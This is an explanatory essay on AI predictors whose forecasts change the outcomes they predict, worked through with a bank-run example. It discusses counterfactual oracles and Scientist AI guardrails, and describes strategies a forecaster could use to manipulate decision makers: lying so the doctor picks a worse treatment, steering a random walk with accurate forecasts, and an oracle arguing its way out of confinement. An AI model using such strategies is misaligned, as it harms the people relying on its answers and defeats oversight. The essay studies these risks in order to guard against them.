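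Other AI systems are a harder problem, because a depositor who can't get the newspaper's forecast may ask a chatbot and get nearly the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are no longer current, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

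Random withholding by one newspaper therefore measures the effect of removing one forecast while many similar ones remain available. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to publish, but it would understate the total effect of AI forecasts on banks. To measure the total effect, all the systems would have to withhold their answers about the same banks.

People may also respond to an answer without seeing it. If the newspaper has published 10% every month for years, depositors will probably assume 10% in a month when it publishes nothing, and they may also wonder why it didn't publish. Announcing that a coin toss decides which forecasts to withhold would explain the missing forecast, but it wouldn't stop depositors from assuming 10%.

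I know of no direct measurement of how complete consultation records are.

The closest evidence is about a different label, one that records whether writers say they used AI. This label matters because predictors learn from text. If a journalist bases an article about a bank on an AI forecast without saying so, the article enters the training data as though no forecast had influenced it.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-written. They checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed AI use. The detector's false positive rate in independent tests was below 0.1%, so mistaken flags can't explain much of the lack of disclosure.

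Authors disclose AI use more often where publishers ask them to. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found statements of AI use in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025. The figure was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, and 1.3% elsewhere. In computer science, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. But 95 of those submissions contained the same statement, which suggests that some authors copy standard text instead of describing what they did.

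An automatic log would record who requested an answer more reliably than voluntary statements, but it still wouldn't show whether they acted on the answer or whom they told. When consultations go unrecorded, outcomes for answers marked unread look more like outcomes for those marked read, so a model trained on these records will usually underestimate its own influence.

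## Can a question be framed so that the answer cannot affect it?

Yes, the newspaper can do this in two ways, though neither would give it everything it might want to know. It can ask how likely a bank run would be if nobody read the answer, or how likely a run would be after each step that someone might take in response, such as an emergency loan from the central bank.

### If nobody read the answer

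In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle", whose best strategy is to answer as though nobody will read what it writes. For the newspaper, it would work like this:

1. The newspaper asks for the chance of a run, and the system writes an answer.
2. A random draw hides a small share of the answers, say 2%. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
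3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic program waits to find out whether the run happens, then rewards the system under a proper scoring rule.
4. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

Write E for an erasure, o for the answer, and F for the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run). The expected reward is

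P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

When E happens, nobody reads o, so o cannot affect the chance of a run, just as a forecast cannot affect Halley's comet. Under a proper scoring rule, the best answer is therefore the unread risk, which is the chance of a run when nobody reads o. The table shows this for a fragile bank with an unread risk of 30%, using the quadratic score.

| Answer | Score if hidden | Chance of a run if published | Score if published |
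|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 24.6% | 0.62 |
| 90% | −0.14 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | −0.40 | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The counterfactual oracle's reward depends only on the second column, where 30% is best. Hiding some answers works only if the rest earn zero reward. If the newspaper hid 2% of answers but scored all of them, a score maximiser would still answer 100%.

Besides self-fulfilling forecasts, Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that an oracle might persuade people to release it from confinement. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message would succeed. Sending that message doesn't increase a counterfactual oracle's reward, because the system has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time anyone reads it.

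### What the unread answer costs

The oracle describes a world in which nobody heard its answer, and its readers don't live in that world. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the difference by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. So a company that would have made 6, and for which the network predicted 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. (The only self-fulfilling prediction for that company is 10.5.)

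Similarly, an insurer who relied on a published 30% for the fragile bank would charge too much, because publishing that figure lowers the risk. But people often need to know what the risk would be if no one read the prediction to decide whether to act. The doctor whose patient was at risk of a blood clot, for example, needed to know the risk without treatment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future dangers, we want predictions that turn out false because we heeded them.

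An oracle with no reason to steer its readers can still affect them. If a bank has a 65% chance of a run when nobody reads the forecast, the oracle will report 65%, and depositors who read this will run with a probability of about 66%. A published forecast of 10% would also have been accurate, and far better for them. Retraining at least won't move the forecast from 65% towards 90%, because the oracle learns only from cases where nobody read its answer.

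Cases in which the answer is hidden have to keep occurring. At a rate of 2%, the newspaper must ask 50 questions on average to get one training case, and each time it goes without an answer it wanted. The outcome also has to be observable without the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if someone still tests the treatment when the answer is erased.

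The system must also be unable to predict the draw. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes deciding whether to use a case for training only after the system has handled it. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures also select training cases at random. If the system can't tell which answers the draw will hide, it can't be accurate on those and manipulative on the others.

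The system must also believe that its answer might be erased before anyone reads it. Otherwise its expected reward would be zero whatever it wrote, and it would have no reason to tell the truth. With a one-in-a-million chance of erasure, the true answer is still the best one, but its advantage over a false answer is only a millionth of the difference in score, so almost any other motive could outweigh it.

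After an erasure, the newspaper will be tempted to ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. Suppose it may ask up to ten more oracles, one after another, until an answer is not erased. The last oracle reports the unread risk of 30%. The one before it reports the risk if depositors read that 30%, which is about 24.6%. Each earlier oracle likewise reports roughly the risk that the next one's answer would cause, and the first reports about 10%. Retraining followed the same path. If there is no limit on asking again, an answer that every oracle in the chain gives must satisfy f(p) = p, so all three fixed points are possible again, including the panic.

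A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles* describes how the same problem can arise even if no one asks a question twice. Several groups each build a counterfactual oracle and decide separately, at random, whether to hide its answer. When one group hides its answer, people still read the others' answers, so the oracles learn from each other's influence.

The design must also reward each answer separately. A forecast that people read this month may change which banks survive until next month, when the draw will hide some new answers. A system that maximised its total reward over many months could therefore gain by making the surviving banks easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent on one case at a time doesn't favour this strategy, but Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among whole systems by their long-run scores can.

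*Counterfactual Oracles* lists further problems and objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as safe. For example, the oracle might predict that a hostile group will take control of the grading program. The best-scoring answer would then be whatever that group chose to reward. This could happen even if nobody reads the answer before the program grades it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so readers get every answer. But the system then has to use its world model to estimate a bank's risk when nobody reads the forecast. If that model is wrong about banks without forecasts, there are no real cases with hidden forecasts to correct it. The estimate would have to come from the kinds of evidence that the previous section described.

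Some questions need none of this. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer stays the same when its effect is taken into account. Suppose the newspaper asks which of two banks is more likely to suffer a run. If nobody reads the answer, the risk is 60% for a large bank and 20% for a small one. If naming a bank adds five points to its risk, the large bank is still the best answer. But if naming the small bank adds 60 points, because its depositors are nervous, its risk rises to 80% and it becomes the best-scoring answer.

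### If someone responds in a particular way

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability of the outcome for each possible response. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures under several scenarios for future emissions.

Boeken and colleagues use an epidemic to show how separate forecasts for each policy can help. Suppose the government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. No single forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other lets it happen. But the forecaster can report a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both figures are right, and the government can use them to choose distancing.

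The same approach works for the central bank with the 50% lending threshold. A forecast of "10% with the loan and 90% without it" is accurate whatever the central bank decides.

This works because the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Boeken and colleagues prove that if you know the causal graph but not the strength of any of the effects, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the response separates the forecast from the outcome.

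With separation, the chance of the outcome given each response doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster can simply report it. Suppose instead that some path from the forecast to the outcome bypasses the response. Boeken and colleagues construct a public that reacts along this path so that the outcome has a particular probability exactly when the forecaster did not forecast that probability. No forecast is accurate for such a public. Accurate forecasts can still exist when separation fails, as the three in the newspaper's bank example show, but the graph alone doesn't guarantee one.

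Separation can fail in two ways in the central bank's case. Depositors may read the forecast themselves, so it affects them directly as well as through the loan. Or the central bank may have private information about the troubled bank. A loan would then be a sign of hidden trouble if it followed a low forecast but not if it followed a high one, so what you can infer from the loan would depend on the forecast, even if depositors never read it.

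When depositors cause a bank run, it is hard to find a useful response to condition the forecast on. The forecast affects the outcome through their decisions to withdraw, but "the chance of a run if most depositors withdraw" is close to 100% by definition. Publishing that answer would not change it, but only because the question leaves out whether most depositors will withdraw, which is what the newspaper wanted to know.

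### Misleading the person who decides

Even with perfect separation, the forecaster can influence which response people choose. Boeken and colleagues adapt a 2010 example by Othman and Sandholm. In medical terms, suppose surgery cures 50% of patients and a drug cures 25%, and the doctor picks the treatment with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports these figures, the doctor operates, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for surgery and 25% for the drug, the doctor prescribes the drug and the expected penalty falls to 0.19.

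The lie halves the patient's chance of a cure, and no one will ever detect it from the records, because a quarter of the patients on the drug recover, as forecast, and nobody has surgery.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. They consider rules that score the forecast for the chosen action against the outcome. Under a mild condition, no such rule makes honest forecasting optimal for every way of choosing actions, even if the decision maker acts partly at random. Their proof uses a decision maker who takes an easily predicted action only if the forecaster misstates the event's chance under it. Suppose that chance is 10% under the easy action and 50% under the hard one, and the decision maker takes the easy action only when the forecast for it is 20%. Honest forecasts lead to the hard action and an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. Forecasting 20% leads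 to the easy action and an expected penalty of 0.10, so the forecaster does best by misstating the chance under the action taken, even though that forecast can be checked against outcomes.

Such a decision maker is contrived, so one way around the theorem is to assume a more sensible one. If the doctor always picks the treatment with the highest forecast benefit, the hospital can pay the forecaster according to the actual benefit, say 1 for each cured patient. Misleading the doctor into choosing a worse treatment then costs the forecaster money. But a forecast of 90% for surgery would earn as much as the true 50%, since the doctor operates either way. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding an accuracy bonus smaller than the difference in benefit between any two treatments, so that the forecaster never gains by changing the doctor's choice to earn a larger bonus.

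Their other remedy penalizes only the error, not the variance. For conditional forecasts, it requires at least two outcomes for each action people take. The table compares the methods, with the combined reward defined as the benefit plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier penalty).

| Forecast for surgery | Forecast for the drug | Treatment chosen | Brier penalty | Benefit | Combined pay | Error-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
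| 50% | 25% | Surgery | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | Drug | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 90% | 25% | Surgery | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

Under the combined reward, the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. But it still influences the outcome, and the hospital has only ensured that it does so in favour of curing patients. This is fine if the hospital can include everything it cares about in the reward. If it leaves out side effects, the forecaster has a reason to recommend treatments that cure patients but leave them in pain.

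The error-only penalty doesn't need a formula for benefit, and it works even without separation if an accurate forecast exists. But the penalty is zero for both the honest forecast and the misleading one, so it removes the reward for giving the misleading forecast without discouraging it.

If the doctor gives each treatment to some patients at random, every forecast can be tested. An older method divides the score for the chosen treatment by the probability of choosing it. The expected total is then the sum of the scores for surgery and the drug, however rarely the doctor uses either, so the forecaster can't raise its expected score by changing the doctor's choice. Retraining also becomes much easier. Boeken and colleagues prove that, with separation and some chance of every action, one round of retraining on enough data gives a forecast that is accurate, stable and optimal.

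### Making predictors compete

Choosing at random is unattractive when some options are terrible. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action, even with a small probability, and that tiny probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data. Hudson instead proposes having two predictors compete.

In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough for the hospital to withhold the care that would save most of these patients. A conditional forecast doesn't help if there is only one predictor. The predictor can report 90% without extra care and something even higher with it, so that the hospital withholds the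 care and the deaths are easy to predict.

Now suppose two predictors each give both forecasts. For each option, the hospital believes the more hopeful predictor, then chooses the option that looks best. Each predictor's final score is the score of its forecast for the chosen option minus the score of the other predictor's forecast. If one predictor reports a 95% chance of death with extra care and the other truthfully reports 20%, the hospital believes the 20% and gives the care. Under the Brier score, the liar loses 0.56 and the honest predictor gains 0.56.

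If both lie, the hospital withholds care and both score zero. But either could gain 0.56 by telling the truth, so this is not an equilibrium. Neither predictor can gain by making patients' deaths more predictable, because this improves both scores equally and the improvement cancels out.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital takes the best option and both predictors are honest about it, though they may be somewhat wrong about options the hospital doesn't take. If the hospital randomises among the options it finds acceptable, then under mild conditions the predictors must be honest about all of those too, and the hospital never has to try the terrible ones. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this kind of honesty, so a developer is unlikely to get it by accident.

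The options have to be specific enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the predictors could still influence which dish they order there. The diner can instead list every dish at every restaurant. The list will be long, but the diner can split it in half, ask which half leads to the better meal, and repeat with that half. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand dishes.

A more serious limitation is that the proofs assume both predictors have the true probabilities. Suppose one of them has no information about a certain treatment and always forecasts a 50% chance of a cure, when the true chance is 10%. The better-informed predictor gains 0.16 on average when the doctor chooses that treatment, and nothing when the doctor chooses one that both forecast accurately, so it has a reason to promote the treatment its rival forecasts badly. Two copies of one model would have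 the same information. But if each copy predicts that the other will write exactly what it writes, its expected score is zero whatever it writes, and the competition gives it no reason to be honest.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A simulated user with random preferences chose actions using the predictors' forecasts. Hudson included the forecasts' effect on the user in the gradient so that training would reward predictors for influencing the choice. With ordinary scoring, the predictor became very accurate about whichever action the user took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit both kept rising. The paper gives these results only as plots,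 but the error bars show that the differences were statistically significant.

In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the user and tried to train this out of them. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient on the user's choice, as expected, since the two give nearly the same gradients. Competition between two slightly different versions of the model, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the stop-gradient did. Hudson suggests that the slight disagreement helps because the more accurate version gains when the user takes an action that the other has misjudged. The results were similar with the Brier score, with more than two predictors, and after pretraining on historical data. But these were small networks with an artificial user,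 so it is unclear how well the method would work with a large language model advising people.

### Fixing the consultation variable

The newspaper can also use the consultation variable C as the condition in a question, setting it to 0 (unread) or 1 (read). For the fragile bank, these two questions have very different properties:

| | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run after an answer of p | 30% | f(p) |
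| Accurate answers | 30% | 10%, 60%, 90% |
| Best answer under the quadratic score | 30% | 100% |
| Result of retraining from 75% | 30% | 90% |

Setting C to 0 stops the answer from affecting the outcome, so the response map is flat, and its only fixed point is also the best-scoring answer under any strictly proper scoring rule. The selected answer no longer depends on whether the system searches for the best score or only matches outcomes, or on where it starts. Bengio and colleagues' predictor, the Scientist AI, is meant to answer questions of this kind.

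Setting C to 1 leaves the path from the answer to the outcome in place. Even if you know that depositors read the answer, their reaction still depends on what it said. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, C doesn't separate the answer from the outcome.

Someone has to set C from outside. If the newspaper instead records whether people read each answer and scores the forecast for that case, the system can gain by influencing whether people read it. For a sound bank with an unread risk of 5%, an accurate forecast has an expected Brier penalty of about 0.05 if nobody reads it. If people read it and the response map is the one above, the penalty is 0.09 at either outer fixed point, so the system would do better with an answer dull enough that nobody reads it. For the fragile bank the unread penalty is 0.21, so the system would do better with an answer that everyone shares. This is the same problem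 as in the surgery example, with reading as the treatment. Setting C by a random draw that does not depend on the answer prevents it.

An editor can fix the published figure as well as C, and ask, "What is the chance of a run if depositors read a forecast of 10%?" The true answer is 10%, and the system's reply can't change that as long as depositors see only the stated forecast. The editor could ask about many figures to trace the response map, then publish the calm forecast. But the choice of what to publish would then depend on the replies. If the system replied that publishing 10% would make a run almost certain, the editor would never publish 10%, and nobody would find out that the reply was false. The editor would need to use competing predictors or publish a figure chosen at random from those that seemed tolerable.

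## How does the Scientist AI design treat the influence of its own answers?

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor estimates what would follow from each answer the system might release. If several answers would each come true if released, a written rule in the scaffold (the code around the predictor) picks one. The developers aim to train the predictor to be indifferent to which one is picked.

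LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is building the system. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the predictor is not an agent and that its training does not use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. LawZero wants the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Calculating this posterior means giving every causal theory of the world some prior probability, with more for shorter theories, and then reweighting the theories by how well they explain a fixed dataset. The posterior probability of a bank run is the weighted average of the theories' predictions. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a run would be good or bad.

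### Asking about an answer that nobody reads

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, recognised that a system that only predicts could still choose among several self-fulfilling answers. They wanted every question to have exactly one correct answer, so that a hidden goal could not influence the choice. One proposal was to ask for the probability of an event assuming that the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. The counterfactual oracle answers the same question but learns from cases where its answer was actually erased, whereas the Scientist AI would have to infer the probability from its world model.

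Such a question may have no definite answer if it contradicts the known facts. The probability of a run given a premise x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. For example, the newspaper might include in its question an article that quotes the system's forecast, then ask for the chance of a run if nobody ever saw that forecast. These can't both be true, so training does not determine the answer, and a system with a hidden goal could give whatever answer served that goal. In the 2025 design, a guardrail rejects questions whose premise is impossible or nearly so. A second copy of the predictor also estimates whether releasing the first copy's answer would cause harm, without changing that answer.

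### A variable for the released answer

The 2026 design also covers questions about answers that people do see. Bengio and colleagues give the world model a variable for each answer that the system might release. Its value is either a probability or a symbol meaning that the system released nothing. The variable is separate from the predictor's own estimate, because the scaffold may withhold that estimate or release a different figure. The scaffold can set the variable from outside and ask for

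Q(run | x, do(answer = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and x is what the newspaper knows about the bank. In words, what is the chance of a run if the newspaper releases q?

If everyone reads the forecast and the predictor models the depositors accurately, its reply is f(q). As with the editor's question about a stated forecast, the reply can't change the true answer as long as depositors see only q. Boeken and colleagues call such a target "forecast-invariant".

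The variable partly serves the purpose of the consultation variable C, but it records whether the system released an answer, not whether anyone read it. If some released answers go unread, the reply is an average over read and unread cases. Because the model covers statements in ordinary language, a question could also specify whether depositors read the answer, but the design does not require anyone to record this.

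Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to distinguish setting an answer from observing one. If the newspaper calculates a high forecast from a bank's accounts, that forecast is a sign that the bank is fragile, but a high forecast that an editor picks at random is not. Setting the answer may therefore change the predictor's estimates of later events, but not of earlier ones.

The Scientist AI design also forbids any training signal from flowing back through the answer variable. During training, the predictor may simulate the newspaper releasing a figure, depositors reacting, and a run following. The developers may use this simulation to correct the predictor's estimates, but they must apply a stop-gradient to the released figure. The predictor can then learn that publishing 90% causes panic without getting credit for causing it. The developers also may not choose between versions of the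 predictor based on what happened after release.

These rules don't ensure that the predictor estimates its influence correctly. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes accurate evaluation of such counterfactual questions as an open problem. The 2026 design assumes that every future event follows a causal mechanism that also operated in the past. For example, depositors' reactions to an AI forecast might follow the same mechanism as their past reactions to a credit-rating downgrade. If depositors trust the AI system more than the rating agency, the predictor will underestimate its influence and miscalculate the fixed points.

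### Choosing among consistent answers

For an answer that the system releases, Bengio and colleagues state a consistency condition:

q = Q(run | x, do(answer = q)).

This is the definition of a fixed point, with the predictor's estimate of the response map in place of the real one. The scaffold can ask the predictor about many values of q and find the ones where the reply equals q, so the predictor doesn't have to solve the equation itself. If the estimates are right, the scaffold finds 10%, 60% and 90% for the newspaper's bank.

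The scaffold must then choose by explicit rules that people have audited. The permitted criteria include how closely an answer satisfies the consistency condition, how well calibrated the predictor is on past data, and the probability the predictor assigns to some specified harm after each answer. In the overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a different kind of rule, which can ignore consequences and, for example, pick the answer that commits least about the future. The table applies three such rules to the bank, taking "commits least" to mean closest to 50%.

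| Rule | Answer | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated chance of a run | 10% | 10% |
| Least commitment about the future | 60% | 60% |
| Closest match between q and the reply | Three-way tie | 10%, 60% or 90% |

The rule that ignores consequences picks the fixed point that retraining moves away from and that a score maximiser never chooses. The rule avoids favouring an outcome, but a run on the bank is six times as likely as under the first rule.

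The scaffold may also accept approximate solutions, which can leave it many answers to choose from. If it accepts any figure within 2.3 points of the resulting chance of a run, every figure from about 51% to 95% is acceptable, because the bank's curve runs close to the diagonal over that range. A tolerance this loose can't distinguish the middle fixed point from the panic.

If no answer is consistent, the scaffold can choose the one with the smallest error, but this can have odd results. For the central bank that lends only at forecasts of 50% or more, a forecast of 50% is off by 40 points, and every other forecast is off by more. The scaffold publishes 50%, the central bank lends, and a run is unlikely. If the central bank instead lends only when the forecast is *above* 50%, a forecast of 50% still has the smallest error, but the bank doesn't lend and a run is 90% likely. The scaffold could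 avoid this by choosing an answer based on safety or by giving separate forecasts with and without the loan.

### Consequence-invariance and the random walk

The rule against rewarding consequences is about how developers write the training code. Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which they call consequence-invariance. It uses shuffles of possible futures, which pair up possible worlds that have the same past and leave the prior probabilities unchanged. For example, a shuffle could swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. A predictor is consequence-invariant if applying a shuffle to a whole question never changes its answer. A training process is consequence-invariant if shuffling the predictor before and after an update never changes how likely that update is.

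They prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this invariance. The posterior is a ratio of two prior probabilities, each for an event that includes the dataset. A shuffle preserves prior probabilities by definition, and it doesn't change the dataset because the dataset is in the past. They also argue, less formally, that rewarding a predictor for bringing about a preferred outcome breaks the invariance, because the preference would have to reverse if the outcomes were swapped.

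The paper's main example is a marker that starts at zero on a line of whole numbers and moves one step left or right each turn. The system publishes the probability of a step to the right. The actual probability equals the published figure, except that it never falls below 25% or rises above 75%. (The formula in the paper reverses the inequality, but the rest of the example requires this reading.) Every answer from 25% to 75% is therefore self-fulfilling.

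A predictor with the goal of keeping the marker at +10 could exploit this by publishing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10, 25% whenever it was to the right, and 50% at +10. The marker would take 20 steps on average to reach +10, and would then spend about 78% of its time within one step of it. Every forecast would be exactly right, so no test of accuracy would reveal the steering.

Consequence-invariance rules this out. If the prior treats all published answers as equally likely, there is a shuffle that swaps left and right throughout. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

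Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z).

At zero, the answer has to be 50%. If the answer at +5 is 75%, the answer at −5 must be 25%. The rule that aims for +10 fails because it publishes 75% at all three values.

A predictor that steers toward zero passes the mirror test, because zero is its own mirror image. It would publish 25% to the right of zero and 75% to the left. The opposite rule, which pushes the marker outwards on both sides, also passes. If harm occurs when the marker reaches either +10 or −10, an unbiased walk takes 100 steps on average to cause harm, while the outward rule takes only 18.5. The predictor can therefore make harm happen much sooner, although it can't choose the side.

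Other symmetries might rule out these strategies. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point, and rotating the ring is a shuffle that moves every position. No position is special, so an invariant predictor can't aim for a particular one. But Bengio and colleagues note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the system's language can express them. They don't analyse this. Forecasts about banks have far fewer obvious symmetries than a marker on a ring.

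### A prior can choose the fixed point

The mirror argument assumes that the prior treats all published answers as equally likely. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues consider a prior that instead assigns probability 1 to the system publishing a particular set of self-fulfilling answers. If those answers come from the rule that aims for +10, the predictor gives the same answers, they come true, and the marker goes to +10. This predictor is the exact Bayesian posterior, so it counts as consequence-invariant. They conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

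The same thing can happen with the bank if the newspaper asks "What is the chance of a run?" without setting the released answer. The posterior then averages over the answers the newspaper might release, weighted by their probability under the model. The table shows what happens if the newspaper publishes that average.

| Release that the model expects | Answer to the plain question | Chance of a run if published |
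|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% or 90%, equally likely | 50% | 47.6% |
| Any figure, all equally likely | 48.9% | 46.2% |

In the first two rows, the model's expectation determines the fixed point. The predictor needs no reward for this and no preference about bank runs. The expectation could come from old records in which earlier forecasters published high figures for banks like this one. A neutral prior over all the figures favours neither calm nor panic, but it gives an answer that isn't a fixed point.

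Swapping "10% and calm" with "90% and panic" is a valid shuffle only if the prior makes the two answers equally likely. In that case, an invariant predictor must assign them equal probability. If the prior makes 90% more likely, the swap would change the prior probabilities, so invariance doesn't prevent the predictor from assigning panic a higher probability.

Setting the answer explicitly in the question avoids the problem, because the reply to "What is the chance of a run if the newspaper releases 10%?" doesn't depend on which number the model predicted the newspaper would release. So the newspaper has to ask this kind of question whenever its answer might have an effect.

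### The guardrail releases a different figure

The 2026 design defines the figure q inconsistently. To measure the harm from releasing a figure, Bengio and colleagues take q to be an approximate solution of the consistency condition. But their guardrail, the rule that decides whether to release or withhold a figure, uses q = Q(run | x), the answer to the plain question. As the table shows, this answer need not be a fixed point. Their safety theorem is about the guardrail, so it uses this second definition.

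The guardrail withholds the figure if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α compared with releasing nothing. The next table applies this rule to the fragile bank, with a run as the harm.

| Released figure | Chance of a run | Rise in log-odds above the unread 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 48.9% | 46.2% | 0.7 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.0 |

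With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks answers of 60% and 90%. But if the model assigns equal probability to all releases, its plain answer of 48.9% passes, and publishing it raises the risk of a run from 30% to 46%. A threshold of 0.5 would block this answer too, but the risk would stay at 30% because the guardrail doesn't look for a better answer, such as 10%, which would have calmed the depositors.

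Small increases can also accumulate. If ten releases each raise the log-odds by 0.09 and their effects add up, the risk rises from 30% to 51%, even though each release would pass a threshold of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole sequence of releases, but they have to assume that a guarded system with the exact posterior would stay within it.

A developer could fix the inconsistency by having the scaffold find the consistent answers first, choose one, and then apply the guardrail to it. The proof of the safety theorem would still work, because it applies to any set of predictors that the developer labels dangerous. But the set would be different, so the developer would need new reasons to think the predictors in it are rare.

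### Steering by the scaffold

Choosing 10% over 90% because it leads to fewer runs is steering. The design moves this steering from the predictor to the scaffold, where people can read the rule for choosing a forecast and object to it. In the random walk, a scaffold built to keep the marker to the right of zero could publish 75% every time. Each forecast would be accurate, and the marker would drift right by half a step per turn on average. Consequence-invariance rules out this kind of one-sided steering by the predictor, but the design permits it in the scaffold if someone has approved the rule.

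An explicit selection rule is easier to audit than a predictor that steers without anyone's knowledge. An auditor can find a line of code that picks the fixed point with the lowest estimated harm, but can't easily find a preference for panic in a neural network. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. For example, a calm forecast may prevent a bank run, but if the bank is fraudulent, it may also keep depositors' money there for longer. The rule also relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, and nobody can check those estimates against outcomes for the answers that the scaffold avoids.

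### Records of earlier answers

Within one training run, the dataset is fixed, so the predictor can't gain by changing it. Between runs, Bengio and colleagues allow developers to update the dataset with what happened after the predictor's release. Earlier answers can therefore affect later predictors, as they do in ordinary retraining.

The design limits this effect by storing most statements as claims that somebody made, with the source and date, and leaving the predictor to infer whether they are true. An earlier forecast would enter the data as "the newspaper published a 90% forecast on 3 March". If a bank run followed, the next predictor could attribute part of it to the forecast, whereas a predictor that saw only the run might conclude that the bank was weak.

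This works only if the source is known, and Russell and colleagues found that newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. The records also cover only the figures that the scaffold released.

The 2026 paper also rules out letting deployment results influence the selection of future predictors. An organisation could break this rule by withdrawing a predictor after a disaster and keeping one that did well. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recommend collecting records of incidents and outcomes to support continuing improvement. Under the rule, developers can use these records to improve the scaffold or the monitoring, but not to decide which predictor to keep.

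### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set limit even behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor at any step of training is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a million and C is 50, the probability is at most one in 20,000.

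The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Neither can be computed in practice. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the example given, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. One misconception could produce all the errors. If 1% of predictors mistook gradual manipulation for friendly support, the share making all 10,000 errors could be close to 1%.

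Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. A self-fulfilling panic fits that argument poorly because it doesn't need much coordination. One high forecast and one underestimate of its effect may be enough. About 65% of the figures the newspaper could publish would raise the fragile bank's risk above 30%. The argument therefore gives little reassurance about a single forecast that thousands of depositors read.

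The table lists the main claims that bear on the influence of answers.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
| Rewarding outcomes breaks the formal invariance | Informal argument |
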